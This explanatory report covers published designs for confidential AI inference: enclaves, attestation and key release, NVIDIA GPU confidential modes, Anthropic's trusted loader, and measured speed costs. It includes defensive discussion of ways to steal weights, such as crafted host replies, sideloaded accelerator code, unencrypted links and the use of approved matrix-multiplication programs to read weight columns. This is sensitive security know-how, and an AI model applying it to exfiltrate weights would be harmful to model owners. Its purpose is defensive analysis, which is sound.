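# Frontier developers' published designs for confidential model inference

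## What confidential inference is and which designs have been published

Confidential inference is a way of running an AI model so that its weights, its users' prompts, or both are readable only inside a hardware-isolated part of a machine that can prove which code it runs. During inference, the machine combines a prompt with the weights, which are the numbers produced by training, to generate an answer. Developers of the largest models want to protect the weights from theft, and many of their customers want to keep prompts private from everyone, including the developer. OpenAI argued publicly for the technology in May 2024, and Anthropic outlined a system in June 2025. Apple, Google and Meta already run services that protect prompts this way, and OpenAI is testing one.

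Model weights can be encrypted on disk and prompts can be encrypted as they cross the internet, but the processor needs both in unencrypted form for ordinary inference. At some point, the weights, the prompt and the answer are all unencrypted in memory, where anyone with full control of the machine could copy them.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) starts from the point that model weights are files, and that nearly all of their usefulness comes from being online. The post contrasts them with secrets that can stay offline. A root certificate authority, one of the organisations whose signatures ultimately vouch for the identity of websites, can keep its master key permanently off the internet, and the owner of a cryptocurrency can do the same with a "cold wallet". Some keys do have to be online, and a small security chip can hold those, but such chips support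 only a limited set of operations, which includes signing a message but not running a language model.

Size is a large part of the reason. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights) at 2 bytes each:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

The model is hypothetical, but its size is realistic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, and later calculations use the same 2 TB example. A typical strong encryption key is only 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so encrypting the weights leaves the owner with a much smaller secret to protect. A thief who copies the encrypted file has little use for it without the key, but the owner must still decide which machines may hold the key and the weights together.

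Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work directly on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The alternative is to decrypt the data where the machine's owner cannot see it.

### The three parties

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the people involved into three parties.

The model owner is usually the organisation that trained the model, but it can also be a company that adapts a base model on its own private data. It wants to keep the weights and the architecture (the order and layout of the mathematical operations) secret from the other two parties. The data owner sends the prompts and wants nobody else to read them or the answers. The service provider runs the machines, either in a cloud or on a customer's premises. It benefits from being unable to see what its own computers are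 doing, because it can then host the service while assuring the other two that their secrets are safe from it.

One firm can play more than one part. A developer may rent bare machines from a cloud company and build its own inference service on them, or the cloud company may offer the finished service, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google with Vertex AI. In either case, the design depends on who could read which data.

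Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat each party as a possible attacker of the others, and assume that the attacker controls every machine, network and storage bucket outside the protected region. This assumption covers hackers and bribed employees as well as dishonest companies, because a hacker who has taken over the cloud provider's systems, or an employee who has been bribed, has the same powers as the provider.

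### From start-up to decryption key

The protected region, called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave, is a part of a machine whose memory and execution the hardware shields from the rest. It may contain a single process, a container (a packaged application) or an entire virtual machine. The operating system outside it cannot read its memory, and neither can the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines. The hardware also disables debugging tools that would let an engineer pause and inspect the program. Other software with the same privileges could switch off or bypass a protection that relied on software alone, so Intel and AMD build the isolation into their processors, and Amazon's cloud division builds it into its Nitro servers.

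Besides isolation, the model owner needs a way to check what the server is running, because over a network a real enclave running the agreed program looks much like an ordinary server running a program that steals weights. Suppose the owner of the 2 TB model rents a server in somebody else's data centre, with the encrypted weights stored nearby. In the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the process is roughly as follows.

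1. The server starts, and the hardware takes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and settings loaded at start-up. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing a single byte of the program gives a different one. The measurement covers the boot process, the operating system and the program that will handle the weights.
2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays inside the enclave.
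3. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the new public key. This is the attestation: a signed statement from the hardware saying which code and configuration the environment is running. The enclave sends it to the key server, the service that controls the decryption key for the weights.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If both are right, it encrypts the 32-byte key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the 2 TB of weights and can start answering prompts.

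The last step is key release, which makes the weights readable only where the approved program is running.

This sequence blocks several attacks. If an attacker changes the program to copy the weights to an outside address, the measurement changes and the key server rejects the request. An eavesdropper who records the key server's reply cannot decrypt it without the private key. An impostor without genuine hardware cannot produce a valid signature, as long as the hardware's signing key has stayed secret.

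Attestation identifies code, though, without assessing its quality. A program with a serious bug still produces the expected measurement, so the key server will release the key to it. The comparison is also only as reliable as the list of approved measurements and the people who can edit it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) states that the decision whether to trust an environment ultimately rests with the key server.

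### Confidential weights and confidential prompts

The protections in the example served only the model owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the data owner as an independent aim, so a system may protect the weights, the prompts, or both. Each aim needs its own design because weights and prompts take different routes through the machine.

Confidential inference can protect a model's weights without protecting users' prompts, or the reverse. If the service provider decrypts each prompt before passing it to the enclave, the provider can read the prompts even if the weights remain secret. A company running a model that anybody can download has no weights to hide, but its users may still enter private information such as medical records.

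The 2 TB of weights are one secret with one owner. The enclave can decrypt them once and then use them for a long time, but a single successful theft permanently ends their secrecy. Prompts belong to many owners and arrive continually. A prompt of 2,000 English words is about 12 kilobytes, less than a hundred-millionth of the size of the weights. Some prompt material also comes from storage, such as when the system looks up a customer's documents or reuses an earlier prompt, so a design that protects only the connection between customer and model leaves that material unprotected.

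The main reason to protect weights is to prevent theft. The research organisation RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five levels of security. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. For models dangerous enough to need those levels, the report strongly recommended using confidential computing (the general name for computing inside attested enclaves) when available. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Pattern Labs, co-authored the report, so the recommendation and the later reference design come partly from the same people.

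Prompts often need protection from the developer itself, because a company that can read its users' conversations can also be made to hand them over. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the copyright lawsuit between the New York Times and OpenAI, which compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. Developers also have a commercial motive. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that hospitals, banks, law firms and government agencies have often refused to send sensitive records to an outside AI provider. OpenAI's job advertisement for its Private Computing team describes the goal as keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI".

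This changes who has to check the enclave. When the goal is to protect weights, the developer can run the key server and verify that the enclave is sound. That check does little for a customer who wants to protect prompts from the developer, so the customer, or software acting for the customer, must be able to examine the attestation and know what the attested program does with the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this ability as optional. They note that without it the system may still process prompts confidentially, but the data owner has to take the model owner's word for it.

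### What the developers have published

The documents are of different types, and some apparent differences between the designs only reflect how far along each design was when its developer wrote about it.

In a post of 3 May 2024, OpenAI set out six security measures it wanted the industry to develop. The first is trusted computing for AI accelerators, the chips such as GPUs that perform a model's arithmetic. It would protect both model weights and the data users send. The post describes the properties this hardware should have but does not specify a system that would provide them. It calls confidential computing on GPUs "still nascent" and says success is far from guaranteed.

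Anthropic's post of 18 June 2025 covers both aims. It describes a small program, the trusted loader, that decrypts weights and prompts and passes them to the accelerator. Anthropic calls the account "just a sketch of our research" and says it is too early to predict what features might follow, but it also says it is working on its own implementation. This suggests that a system was under construction in June 2025, with no promise of a product.

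Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, wrote the longer report that accompanied the post. It is the most detailed of the documents on how the parts fit together. It follows the weights from encryption through storage to the enclave, covers the environment where engineers build the enclave's software, and lists ways each part could fail. But it is a reference design for others to adapt and does not describe Anthropic's current servers. It also leaves out training and backups, though it warns that an insecure backup of the weights could defeat all the protection around inference.

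The remaining systems prioritize protecting prompts. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta all have versions in production. The essay's guess that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably building their own was right about OpenAI. Faisal reports that OpenAI introduced Private Inference at DevDay on 29 September 2026, and that chief executive Sam Altman announced a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November. OpenAI's product page lists Private Inference as an alpha, an early test version, and the company has given no date for general release.

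Much less is public about how Private Inference works than about the 2025 designs, even though the product seems closer to use. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026) that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical implementation or the names of participating customers.

| Date | Document or system | What it is meant to protect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Post by OpenAI | Weights and user data | Statement of aims |
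| 18 June 2025 | Post by Anthropic | Weights and user data | Sketch of a system then under construction |
| June 2025 | Report by Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Weights, user data, or both | Reference design, version 1.0 |
| — | Services run by Apple, Google and Meta | Chiefly prompts and answers | In production |
| Introduced 29 September 2026; pilot announced 25 November 2026 | OpenAI's Private Inference | Prompts and answers | Alpha test with a small group of business customers |

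## Extending protection from the processor to the AI accelerator

The accelerator that does most of a model's arithmetic is separate from the server's main processor (the CPU). An enclave on the CPU does not cover the weights and the prompt once they leave it for the accelerator, which has its own memory, firmware and debugging tools. In its 2024 post, OpenAI wanted the industry to extend the protection to the accelerator.

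### OpenAI's three properties

Weights have to be online, so their owners cannot protect them like a root certificate key, which its holders can split into pieces and keep under guard so that nobody can use it alone. The servers that answer users have to use the weights, and anyone with an internet connection can send those servers a request. Engineers also need the weights on research machines to develop new models, and every login to those machines is another possible way for a thief to get in.

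OpenAI listed three properties that it hoped better hardware would provide.

A GPU must first be able to prove that it is genuine and unaltered. Without this proof, called an attestation, a dishonest data centre operator could write software that imitates a GPU, or load modified firmware onto a real one, and save a copy of any weights it receives. A model owner who checks the attestation would refuse to send weights to an imitation or modified GPU.

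OpenAI also wanted weights to stay encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU. In an ordinary server, an attacker who controls the operating system can copy the weights from the CPU's memory without touching the GPU. If the GPU alone could decrypt them, the attacker would find only encrypted copies in storage and in the CPU's memory. OpenAI described this as an added layer of defence in case an attacker has already broken into the host or the storage.

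The remaining property is a unique cryptographic identity for each GPU, which would let people encrypt weights and prompts to particular GPUs or groups of GPUs. If a thief copied the encrypted 2 TB file and owned some genuine GPUs, those GPUs would pass a test of authenticity but could not decrypt the file, because the owner had encrypted it to other machines. A customer's device could also encrypt a prompt to the GPUs that will process it, so that the web servers in between could not read it.

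OpenAI cautioned that confidential computing for GPUs was only just reaching the market, in early versions, and that both the hardware and the software needed investment before they could run large language models at the necessary scale and speed. Researchers had also found vulnerabilities in the CPU versions, and OpenAI expected the GPU versions to have flaws too.

Partly for that reason, the post proposed five other measures alongside trusted computing. The first was network isolation, so that AI systems could work without an internet connection and a program holding decrypted weights would have nowhere to send them. The second was tighter data centre security, with rules requiring two people to be present for sensitive work and research into remote "kill switches" that could isolate a site or wipe its data. The others were audits designed for AI companies, the use of AI in cyber defence,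 and continued research, including attempts to defeat trusted computing and the other four measures. OpenAI assumed that individual controls would fail and wanted the system as a whole to survive those failures.

OpenAI did not describe the program that would handle the decrypted weights or say who would review it. It wrote that only GPUs belonging to "authorized parties" should be able to decrypt the weights, but did not say who would authorize them or hold the keys. It also did not explain how anyone could check that the running program matched the reviewed source code. Without those checks, a GPU with all three properties could still release the weights to a faulty program.

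### Accelerators with built-in protection

A year later, Pattern Labs and Anthropic described specific ways to achieve this general aim. They distinguished accelerators with their own TEE, which they called native support, from ordinary accelerators attached to a TEE on the CPU.

With native support, the accelerator decrypts the data it receives, keeps the readable version in its private memory, and encrypts the answer before sending it out. While working, it disables memory dumps, which would copy out its contents, and performance counters, which record activity that an attacker could use to work out what it is processing.

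In the simplest version, the accelerator is the only TEE. It either generates the decryption key itself or gets it from a key server that has checked its attestation. The CPU passes along encrypted data that it cannot read, so the programs running on it don't need an enclave. In the running example, the 2 TB of weights would stay encrypted from storage, through the CPU's memory, to the accelerator. This version most closely matches OpenAI's idea of encrypting weights and prompts to particular GPUs. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes hardware extensions that create TEEs inside accelerators made by Graphcore.

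The drawback is that no program on the CPU can read the prompt, even for routine work. For example, developers first have to split text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and they usually do this on a CPU. With a single TEE, they would have to do it on the user's device or the accelerator instead.

The other version of native support uses two TEEs, one on the CPU and one on the accelerator. The CPU enclave decrypts the weights and prompts, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them there. The data is readable inside both TEEs but encrypted on the connection between them.

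NVIDIA's GPUs use the two-TEE arrangement. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how it works on the Hopper generation (which includes the H100 and H200) and its successor, Blackwell (which includes the B200 and B300).

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual machine whose memory the host cannot read. This requires an Intel CPU with a feature called TDX or an AMD CPU with one called SEV.
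2. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret over a connection that others can observe.
3. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation. The GPU will run programs only after this check succeeds.
4. To send data, the driver encrypts it and places it in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU collects the data and decrypts it.

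The bounce buffer is necessary because the confidential virtual machine blocks outside devices, including the GPU, from its private memory. Anyone who controls the server can read the buffer, but it holds only encrypted data. Each message also carries a tag that reveals whether anyone has altered it. Both ends count the messages, so they reject a valid message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

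Once data is inside a Hopper GPU running in confidential mode, hardware firewalls protect it by blocking the CPU and other GPUs from the GPU's protected memory, according to an article in ACM Queue. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) states that the GPU does not encrypt that memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states at one point that data stays encrypted in GPU memory too, but its detailed list of what the hardware encrypts covers only the connections into and between GPUs, so the memory is probably unencrypted.

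NVIDIA's arrangement gives a weaker form of what OpenAI wanted, because software on the CPU side can still read the secrets. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out a reference design in which the key server releases the model's decryption key into the protected virtual machine on the CPU. The prompt can take a similar route. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a prototype in which the user's laptop agrees on a secret with the enclave on the CPU, not with the GPU. The model owner and the user must therefore also trust the operating system and other software inside the virtual machine.

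### Attaching an ordinary accelerator

When an accelerator has no TEE, or the operator doesn't use the one it has, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest bridging, which makes the accelerator an extension of the enclave on the CPU. The enclave decrypts the weights and prompts and sends them to the accelerator unencrypted, so the design depends on blocking all other access to the accelerator.

One way to extend protection to the accelerator is to restrict access to it in hardware. The CPU can reserve some cores for the enclave and allow only those cores to run code that reaches the accelerator. The accelerator can also have a memory region for incoming data that outside programs can write to but not read, with a matching region in the enclave for the answers.

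Alternatively, engineers can treat the entire virtual machine as the enclave and assign the accelerator to it. The connection to the accelerator then needs no special handling, because everything in the virtual machine is inside the enclave. But the enclave also contains a full operating system and its background services, most of which a smaller enclave would leave out, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

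| Arrangement | On the CPU side | On the connection to the accelerator | Inside the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native support, one TEE | Encrypted | Encrypted | Readable |
| Native support, two TEEs | Readable inside the enclave | Encrypted | Readable |
| Bridging, access restricted by hardware | Readable inside the enclave | Readable | Readable |
| Bridging, whole virtual machine as the TEE | Readable inside the virtual machine | Readable | Readable |

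Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging "not airtight" because of that unencrypted connection. Their example is a side-channel attack, in which someone works out a secret from an indirect effect such as timing. A more direct method is to record the traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that engineers commonly debug new chips with analysers that sit between a server and a device and copy everything that passes. Someone with physical access to a bridged system could use similar equipment to record the weights, all of which cross the connection whenever the server loads the model.

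Bridging also requires an accelerator that isolates its memory and disables its debugging tools. Otherwise, an attacker could read the data after it arrives.

Anthropic's 2025 design resembles the version that treats a virtual machine as the enclave. Its trusted loader runs in a virtual machine that the hypervisor keeps separate from the rest of the server. Encrypted host memory would have protected the loader against a malicious hypervisor, but Anthropic said the features for sharing such memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. Anthropic said it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building until those features matured.

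### Connecting several accelerators

A 2 TB model is too large for any single GPU, so the operator has to divide it among several. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results many times for every token they produce. An eavesdropper on the connections between the GPUs would see data derived from both the prompts and the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left this problem out of their report and treated the accelerator as one device connected to one host.

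NVIDIA connects the GPUs in a server with a high-speed link called NVLink. On eight-GPU Hopper servers, confidential mode assigns all eight GPUs to one virtual machine, but NVIDIA leaves the traffic between them unencrypted to improve performance. Other virtual machines cannot access the group, but a person who managed to tap the links could read the traffic.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic for groups of up to eight GPUs, but the feature became available some time after the chips did. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user reported that NVLink did not appear when they started a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. Another participant replied that a later driver release would support the B200, and a user eventually confirmed that it was working.

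Eight GPUs may or may not be enough for the example model. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory on each B200:

8 × 183 GB = 1,464 GB, or about 1.5 TB

The 2 TB of weights do not fit. The newer B300 has 288 GB per GPU, according to Supermicro's *Secure AI*, a page from a company that sells servers containing it:

8 × 288 GB = 2,304 GB, or about 2.3 TB

The weights fit this time, with about 300 GB to spare, or 38 GB per GPU. But 288 GB is the advertised capacity, and the usable amount will be somewhat smaller. The remaining space also has to hold the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation so the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text for every new token. The cache grows with conversation length and the number of users, so a B300 server could run the model but might not be able to serve many long conversations at once.

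The result depends heavily on assuming 2 bytes per parameter. Operators often store weights at lower precision to save space, and at 1 byte each the same model takes 1 TB. It would then fit on eight B200s with more than 460 GB left over.

An operator who needs more than eight Blackwell GPUs can spread the model over two servers, but confidential mode makes this harder. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly and send the data to another server. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, then to the second server's CPU, and then to the other GPU. They did not measure how much time this adds.

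NVIDIA's next generation protects a larger group of GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack that combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, and its product page describes the rack as in full production. Even if each GPU had only the B200's 183 GB of memory, the rack would hold about 13 TB, several times what the example model needs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance close to that of unencrypted operation, but the measurements discussed below all come from Hopper and Blackwell.

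### What the protection costs in speed

OpenAI's concerns in 2024 were partly about performance, which several groups had measured by 2026. In a post about Blackwell, NVIDIA reported tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on its B300 hardware. Turning on confidential mode reduced tokens produced per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA used serving software that it had helped adapt to confidential mode.

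Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, got similar results with well-configured software. They ran each test on the same machine with and without the protection. A model with 229 billion parameters on eight B200s lost about 3% of its speed when it handled 32 requests at a time and wrote answers of 2,048 tokens. It lost 14.4% when the answers were 256 tokens.

The length of the answer matters because the GPUs process the whole prompt before they produce the first token. They exchange a lot of data during this stage, and encrypting it takes time. A long answer spreads that initial delay over more tokens. Using fewer GPUs also reduces the loss because there is less traffic to encrypt. On four GPUs the loss was about 1.5%, and they produced 94% as many tokens per second as all eight.

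Much larger losses came from software that nobody had adapted to confidential mode. A program on the CPU directs the GPU by sending it commands, and confidential mode encrypts these as well. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took 3.45 microseconds (millionths of a second) without the protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of 12.25. They then tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, on a single B200. For each round of new tokens, it sent the GPU about 185 commands:

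185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The time per round rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, almost exactly the increase the calculation predicts. As a result, the server produced a third fewer tokens per second, although the GPU did its arithmetic as fast as before.

Sending fewer commands to the accelerator can reduce the slowdown from confidential mode. NVIDIA's software can record a long sequence of operations as a CUDA graph and replay it with a single command. In an artificial test with 181 operations per round, confidential mode made each round take 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent the operations separately, but only 1.04 times as long when the whole sequence was in one graph.

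Another delay occurs when the GPU sends each new token back to the CPU. The CPU normally prepares the next round during this small transfer, but in confidential mode it has to wait, which leaves the GPU idle. This slowed the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, by 34% to 39% with one small model. Asad and Grunseid moved the transfer to a separate part of the program so that the rest could keep running. With a different model on one GPU, the adapted software had a median slowdown of 1.2% across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and 6.5% in the worst case.

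Verma and Drean also found that confidential mode slowed adapted software much less than unadapted software. They work at Tinfoil, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells confidential inference, though their figures are less favorable than NVIDIA's. On Blackwell, confidential mode increased the delay between tokens by about 1% with software adapted to it. With vLLM, the delay grew by about 30% on a busy server and more than doubled on a lightly used one, where each round contained too little work to hide the extra delay.

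Results for the older Hopper chips also vary. Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4–8% on the H100, which shrank as the GPU processed more requests at once and longer prompts. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses between 11.5% and 20.2% for two models on a single H100. The larger model also reached its maximum load sooner with the protection on, so an operator would have to plan for more than the average slowdown.

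Loading the model takes longer too. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a GPU at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 GB per second without encryption. Splitting the 2 TB model across eight B300s puts 250 GB on each GPU. If all eight could load at once, loading would take about 25 seconds at the faster encrypted rate and 71 seconds at the slower one, compared with about 5 seconds without encryption. The difference is trivial for a server that keeps the same model in memory for days, but it would matter more to an operator who switches models often.

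Newer hardware could remove part of this overhead. A standard called TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine accept a GPU as a trusted device, so the two can exchange data without the bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in 2025 that Blackwell could use TDISP with a compatible CPU and suitable firmware and drivers. But *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested confidential inference on the H200, noted that NVIDIA did not yet support the Intel and AMD versions of this technology on its confidential GPUs.

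All of these are measurements of speed. Asad and Grunseid state that they assumed the hardware was secure and did not test whether an attacker could get past its protections.

### Chips from other companies

NVIDIA has published far more about its own protection than OpenAI has about its new accelerator. On 24 June, OpenAI (2026) and the semiconductor company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, an inference chip, and planned the first deployments for the end of the year. The announcement covers energy efficiency, memory, networking and the nine-month design process. It does not mention attestation, encryption or a TEE, so it leaves open whether Jalapeño has any of the three properties that OpenAI wanted from GPU makers two years earlier. OpenAI promised a technical report, but said it would cover performance.

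Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. It gave NVIDIA's H100 as an example of one that did but named none that didn't, so its post doesn't show whether Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips had full support. Anthropic urged the remaining hardware designers to add the feature. It argued that if an accelerator could provide its own attestation, people would need to trust far fewer parts of a system like Anthropic's.

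## The trusted loader, the small program that sees the weights

If an accelerator cannot decrypt the weights itself, a program on the CPU has to do it. In its June 2025 post, Anthropic assigned decryption to the trusted loader and denied the rest of the inference software access to the decrypted weights.

### How Anthropic divides the server

A request to Claude, Anthropic's language model, passes through two kinds of server. The API server receives the prompt, splits it into tokens and runs most of the other request logic. The inference server runs the model on accelerators, and only this server needs the weights.

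Engineers may change the inference server's code often, for example to support a new model or answer more requests per second. Anthropic puts most of this code on what it calls the "untrusted" side, where it can pass along encrypted weights but cannot decrypt them. The loader, in its own isolated virtual machine, decrypts incoming data, sends it to the accelerator, starts calculations there and returns encrypted results.

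The inference server sends data and programs to the loader and gets results back, much as it would with a chip, so Anthropic calls the loader a "virtual accelerator". The loader contains no details of any model's architecture, because those come with the programs. Engineers can therefore add a layer to the model without changing the loader.

This flexibility is dangerous because an accelerator will carry out any calculation on the contents of its memory, including one that copies the weights into the result. The virtual accelerator therefore accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure build server. The signature shows that several engineers have reviewed the code.

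Anthropic describes these parts without setting out every message between them. For the 2 TB example model, starting up would go roughly like this:

1. The loader's virtual machine starts and proves to the key server which code it is running. The key server releases the decryption key.
2. The inference server fetches the encrypted weights from storage and passes them to the loader.
3. The loader decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerators. It can work through the file in blocks, so it never needs to hold all 2 TB at once.
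4. The inference server sends the program that contains the model's operations. The loader checks the signature and rejects the program if anyone has altered it.

The weights first become readable in step 3, in the loader's memory. The accelerators then hold a readable copy for as long as the model is in service.

A customer's request then takes this route:

1. The API server decrypts the prompt, turns it into tokens, encrypts them again and sends them to the inference server.
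2. The inference server passes the encrypted tokens to the loader and asks it to run the approved program.
3. The loader decrypts the tokens and sends them to the accelerators, which combine them with the weights already in their memory.
4. The loader encrypts the output and returns it. The inference server forwards it to the API server, which sends the answer to the customer.

The weights stay on the accelerators while the model generates an answer. A 500-token answer takes about 500 rounds of calculation, and none of them requires the accelerators to send a weight back to the CPU.

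| Place | Weights | Prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Outside the scope of the post |
| API server | Absent | Readable |
| Untrusted part of the inference server | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Loader's virtual machine | Readable while loading | Readable |
| Connection to the accelerator | Readable, unless the accelerator supports encryption | Readable, unless the accelerator supports encryption |
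| Accelerator | Readable | Readable |

### The reference enclave and its launcher

The reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic has a similar program inside the enclave, called a "model loader and invoker". It receives encrypted weights from the model owner and encrypted prompts from the data owner, decrypts both, and runs the model.

"Loader" also refers to a program outside the enclave that starts the enclave and carries its messages. "Launcher" is a clearer name for that program. The loader inside the enclave must be trusted because it can read everything. The launcher runs on the service provider's machine and should not be able to read anything, so it does not need to be trusted.

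The enclave has no network connection of its own and can communicate only through a predefined tunnel to the host machine. Programs on the host relay its traffic to the storage that holds the encrypted weights, to the key server, and to customers. An attacker may control the host, so the enclave has to encrypt this traffic and check who is at the other end.

An attacker who controls the launcher can refuse to start the enclave, or can delay or drop its messages. The attacker can also answer the enclave's requests with malformed data. For example, when the enclave looks up the key server's address, a program on the host may supply the reply. If the enclave's code for reading such replies has a bug, a carefully crafted reply could let the attacker run code inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the same danger for the software that contacts the key server and the software that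 sets up encrypted connections.

Anyone with a copy of the program inside the enclave could reverse-engineer it, so the model owner must not put keys or other secrets in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program to be generic, so that it can load many different models. Each model's architecture arrives as encrypted data along with the weights.

Anthropic's design is also generic, but it handles the architecture differently. The untrusted side supplies the model's operations as a signed program. The signature shows who approved the program and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not hide the contents. Anthropic does not say whether it would also encrypt these programs. If it did not, an intruder on the untrusted side could learn the architecture without obtaining any weights.

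The two designs also differ in who owns the code outside the boundary. In the reference design, the service provider owns the launcher and the other outside programs, so the boundary separates one company from another. In Anthropic's design, much of the untrusted code is Anthropic's own, and the boundary limits what a bug in that code, or an intruder who has taken it over, can reach.

### Why a smaller program is easier to protect

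Any line of code inside the boundary could expose the weights. A small loader gives reviewers less code to read than a complete inference server would, so they can examine it more closely.

The loader also changes less often than the inference server. Suppose engineers release a new version of the server every week and a new loader twice a year. If the whole server were inside the boundary, they would have to scrutinize 52 versions a year as closely as they do the loader. Each version would also have a new measurement, so the key server's operators would have to approve 52 new values and withdraw the old ones. With a separate loader, they do this twice a year. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed enclave program might not need frequent changes, because one version can serve a wide range of models.

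Much of the code in an enclave comes from outside the company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention the Linux kernel, the packaging software Docker, language interpreters such as Python, and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. A flaw in any of these could compromise the enclave, and so could malicious code added before the developer downloads them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise builders to start from an empty container image, add only the libraries the program needs, and audit those libraries.

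Treating a whole virtual machine as the enclave works against this advice, because the operating system that comes with it may include a remote login service, a log collector and an updater. These programs can cause harm without being malicious. For example, many systems save a copy of a program's memory when it crashes, so that engineers can find the cause. If the loader crashed while decrypting the weights, that copy could contain part of them, and an ordinary log collector could then send it elsewhere.

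Anthropic's design reduces this problem but does not remove it. The loader runs in its own virtual machine, so most of the inference software and its libraries can stay in another. But the loader's virtual machine still needs an operating system and, presumably, the accelerator's driver. Anthropic calls the loader small but does not give its size or list what runs beside it, so outsiders cannot compare it with a minimal enclave.

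A small loader also doesn't protect against flaws in the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker might "sideload" an extra program onto the chip, bypassing the normal route. That program could read the weights from the accelerator's memory even if the loader had no bugs and checked every signature correctly.

### "No matter what the rest of the system does"

Anthropic claims that if the loader runs correctly, the design meets the confidentiality requirements "no matter what the rest of the system does". An intruder who took over the entire untrusted part of the inference server would find only encrypted weights there.

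The claim depends heavily on what "correctly" includes. The loader has to read messages from a machine that an attacker may control, and small mistakes in such code can be serious. For example, a message might contain 10 bytes of data but give its length as 10,000. If the loader doesn't check the length, it might copy 10,000 bytes into its reply, including whatever is next to the message in memory, which could be decrypted weights or the key.

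The signed programs have to be safe as well, and this is harder to judge than it may seem. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If *W* is a table of weights and *x* is a list of numbers entering that layer of the model, the accelerator computes:

output = *W* × *x*

If *x* is 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, the output is exactly the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second column, and so on. If a program lets its caller choose *x* and see the output, the caller can read a table with 10,000 columns in 10,000 calls. The program would contain only an ordinary multiplication, so a reviewer looking for code that copies weights might well approve it.

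A safer program accepts tokens, runs the complete model and returns only the tokens of the answer. But engineers have good reasons to want more output, such as the numbers passing between two layers, which may help them find out why a new version gives worse answers. A signed program that returns those numbers could be useful in testing but dangerous in a loader that holds the real weights.

Programs that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. One might save intermediate numbers in the accelerator's memory, and another might return the contents of that area. The untrusted server decides which approved programs to run, in which order and on which data, so reviewers have to consider combinations as well as individual programs. They also need a way to withdraw a program after someone finds a flaw in it, because its signature will still be valid. Anthropic does not describe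 how the loader would recognise a withdrawn program.

Encrypting the results protects them from the untrusted server that carries them, but not from the person who receives them. A thief can be a paying customer, or can break into the API server, which decrypts the results.

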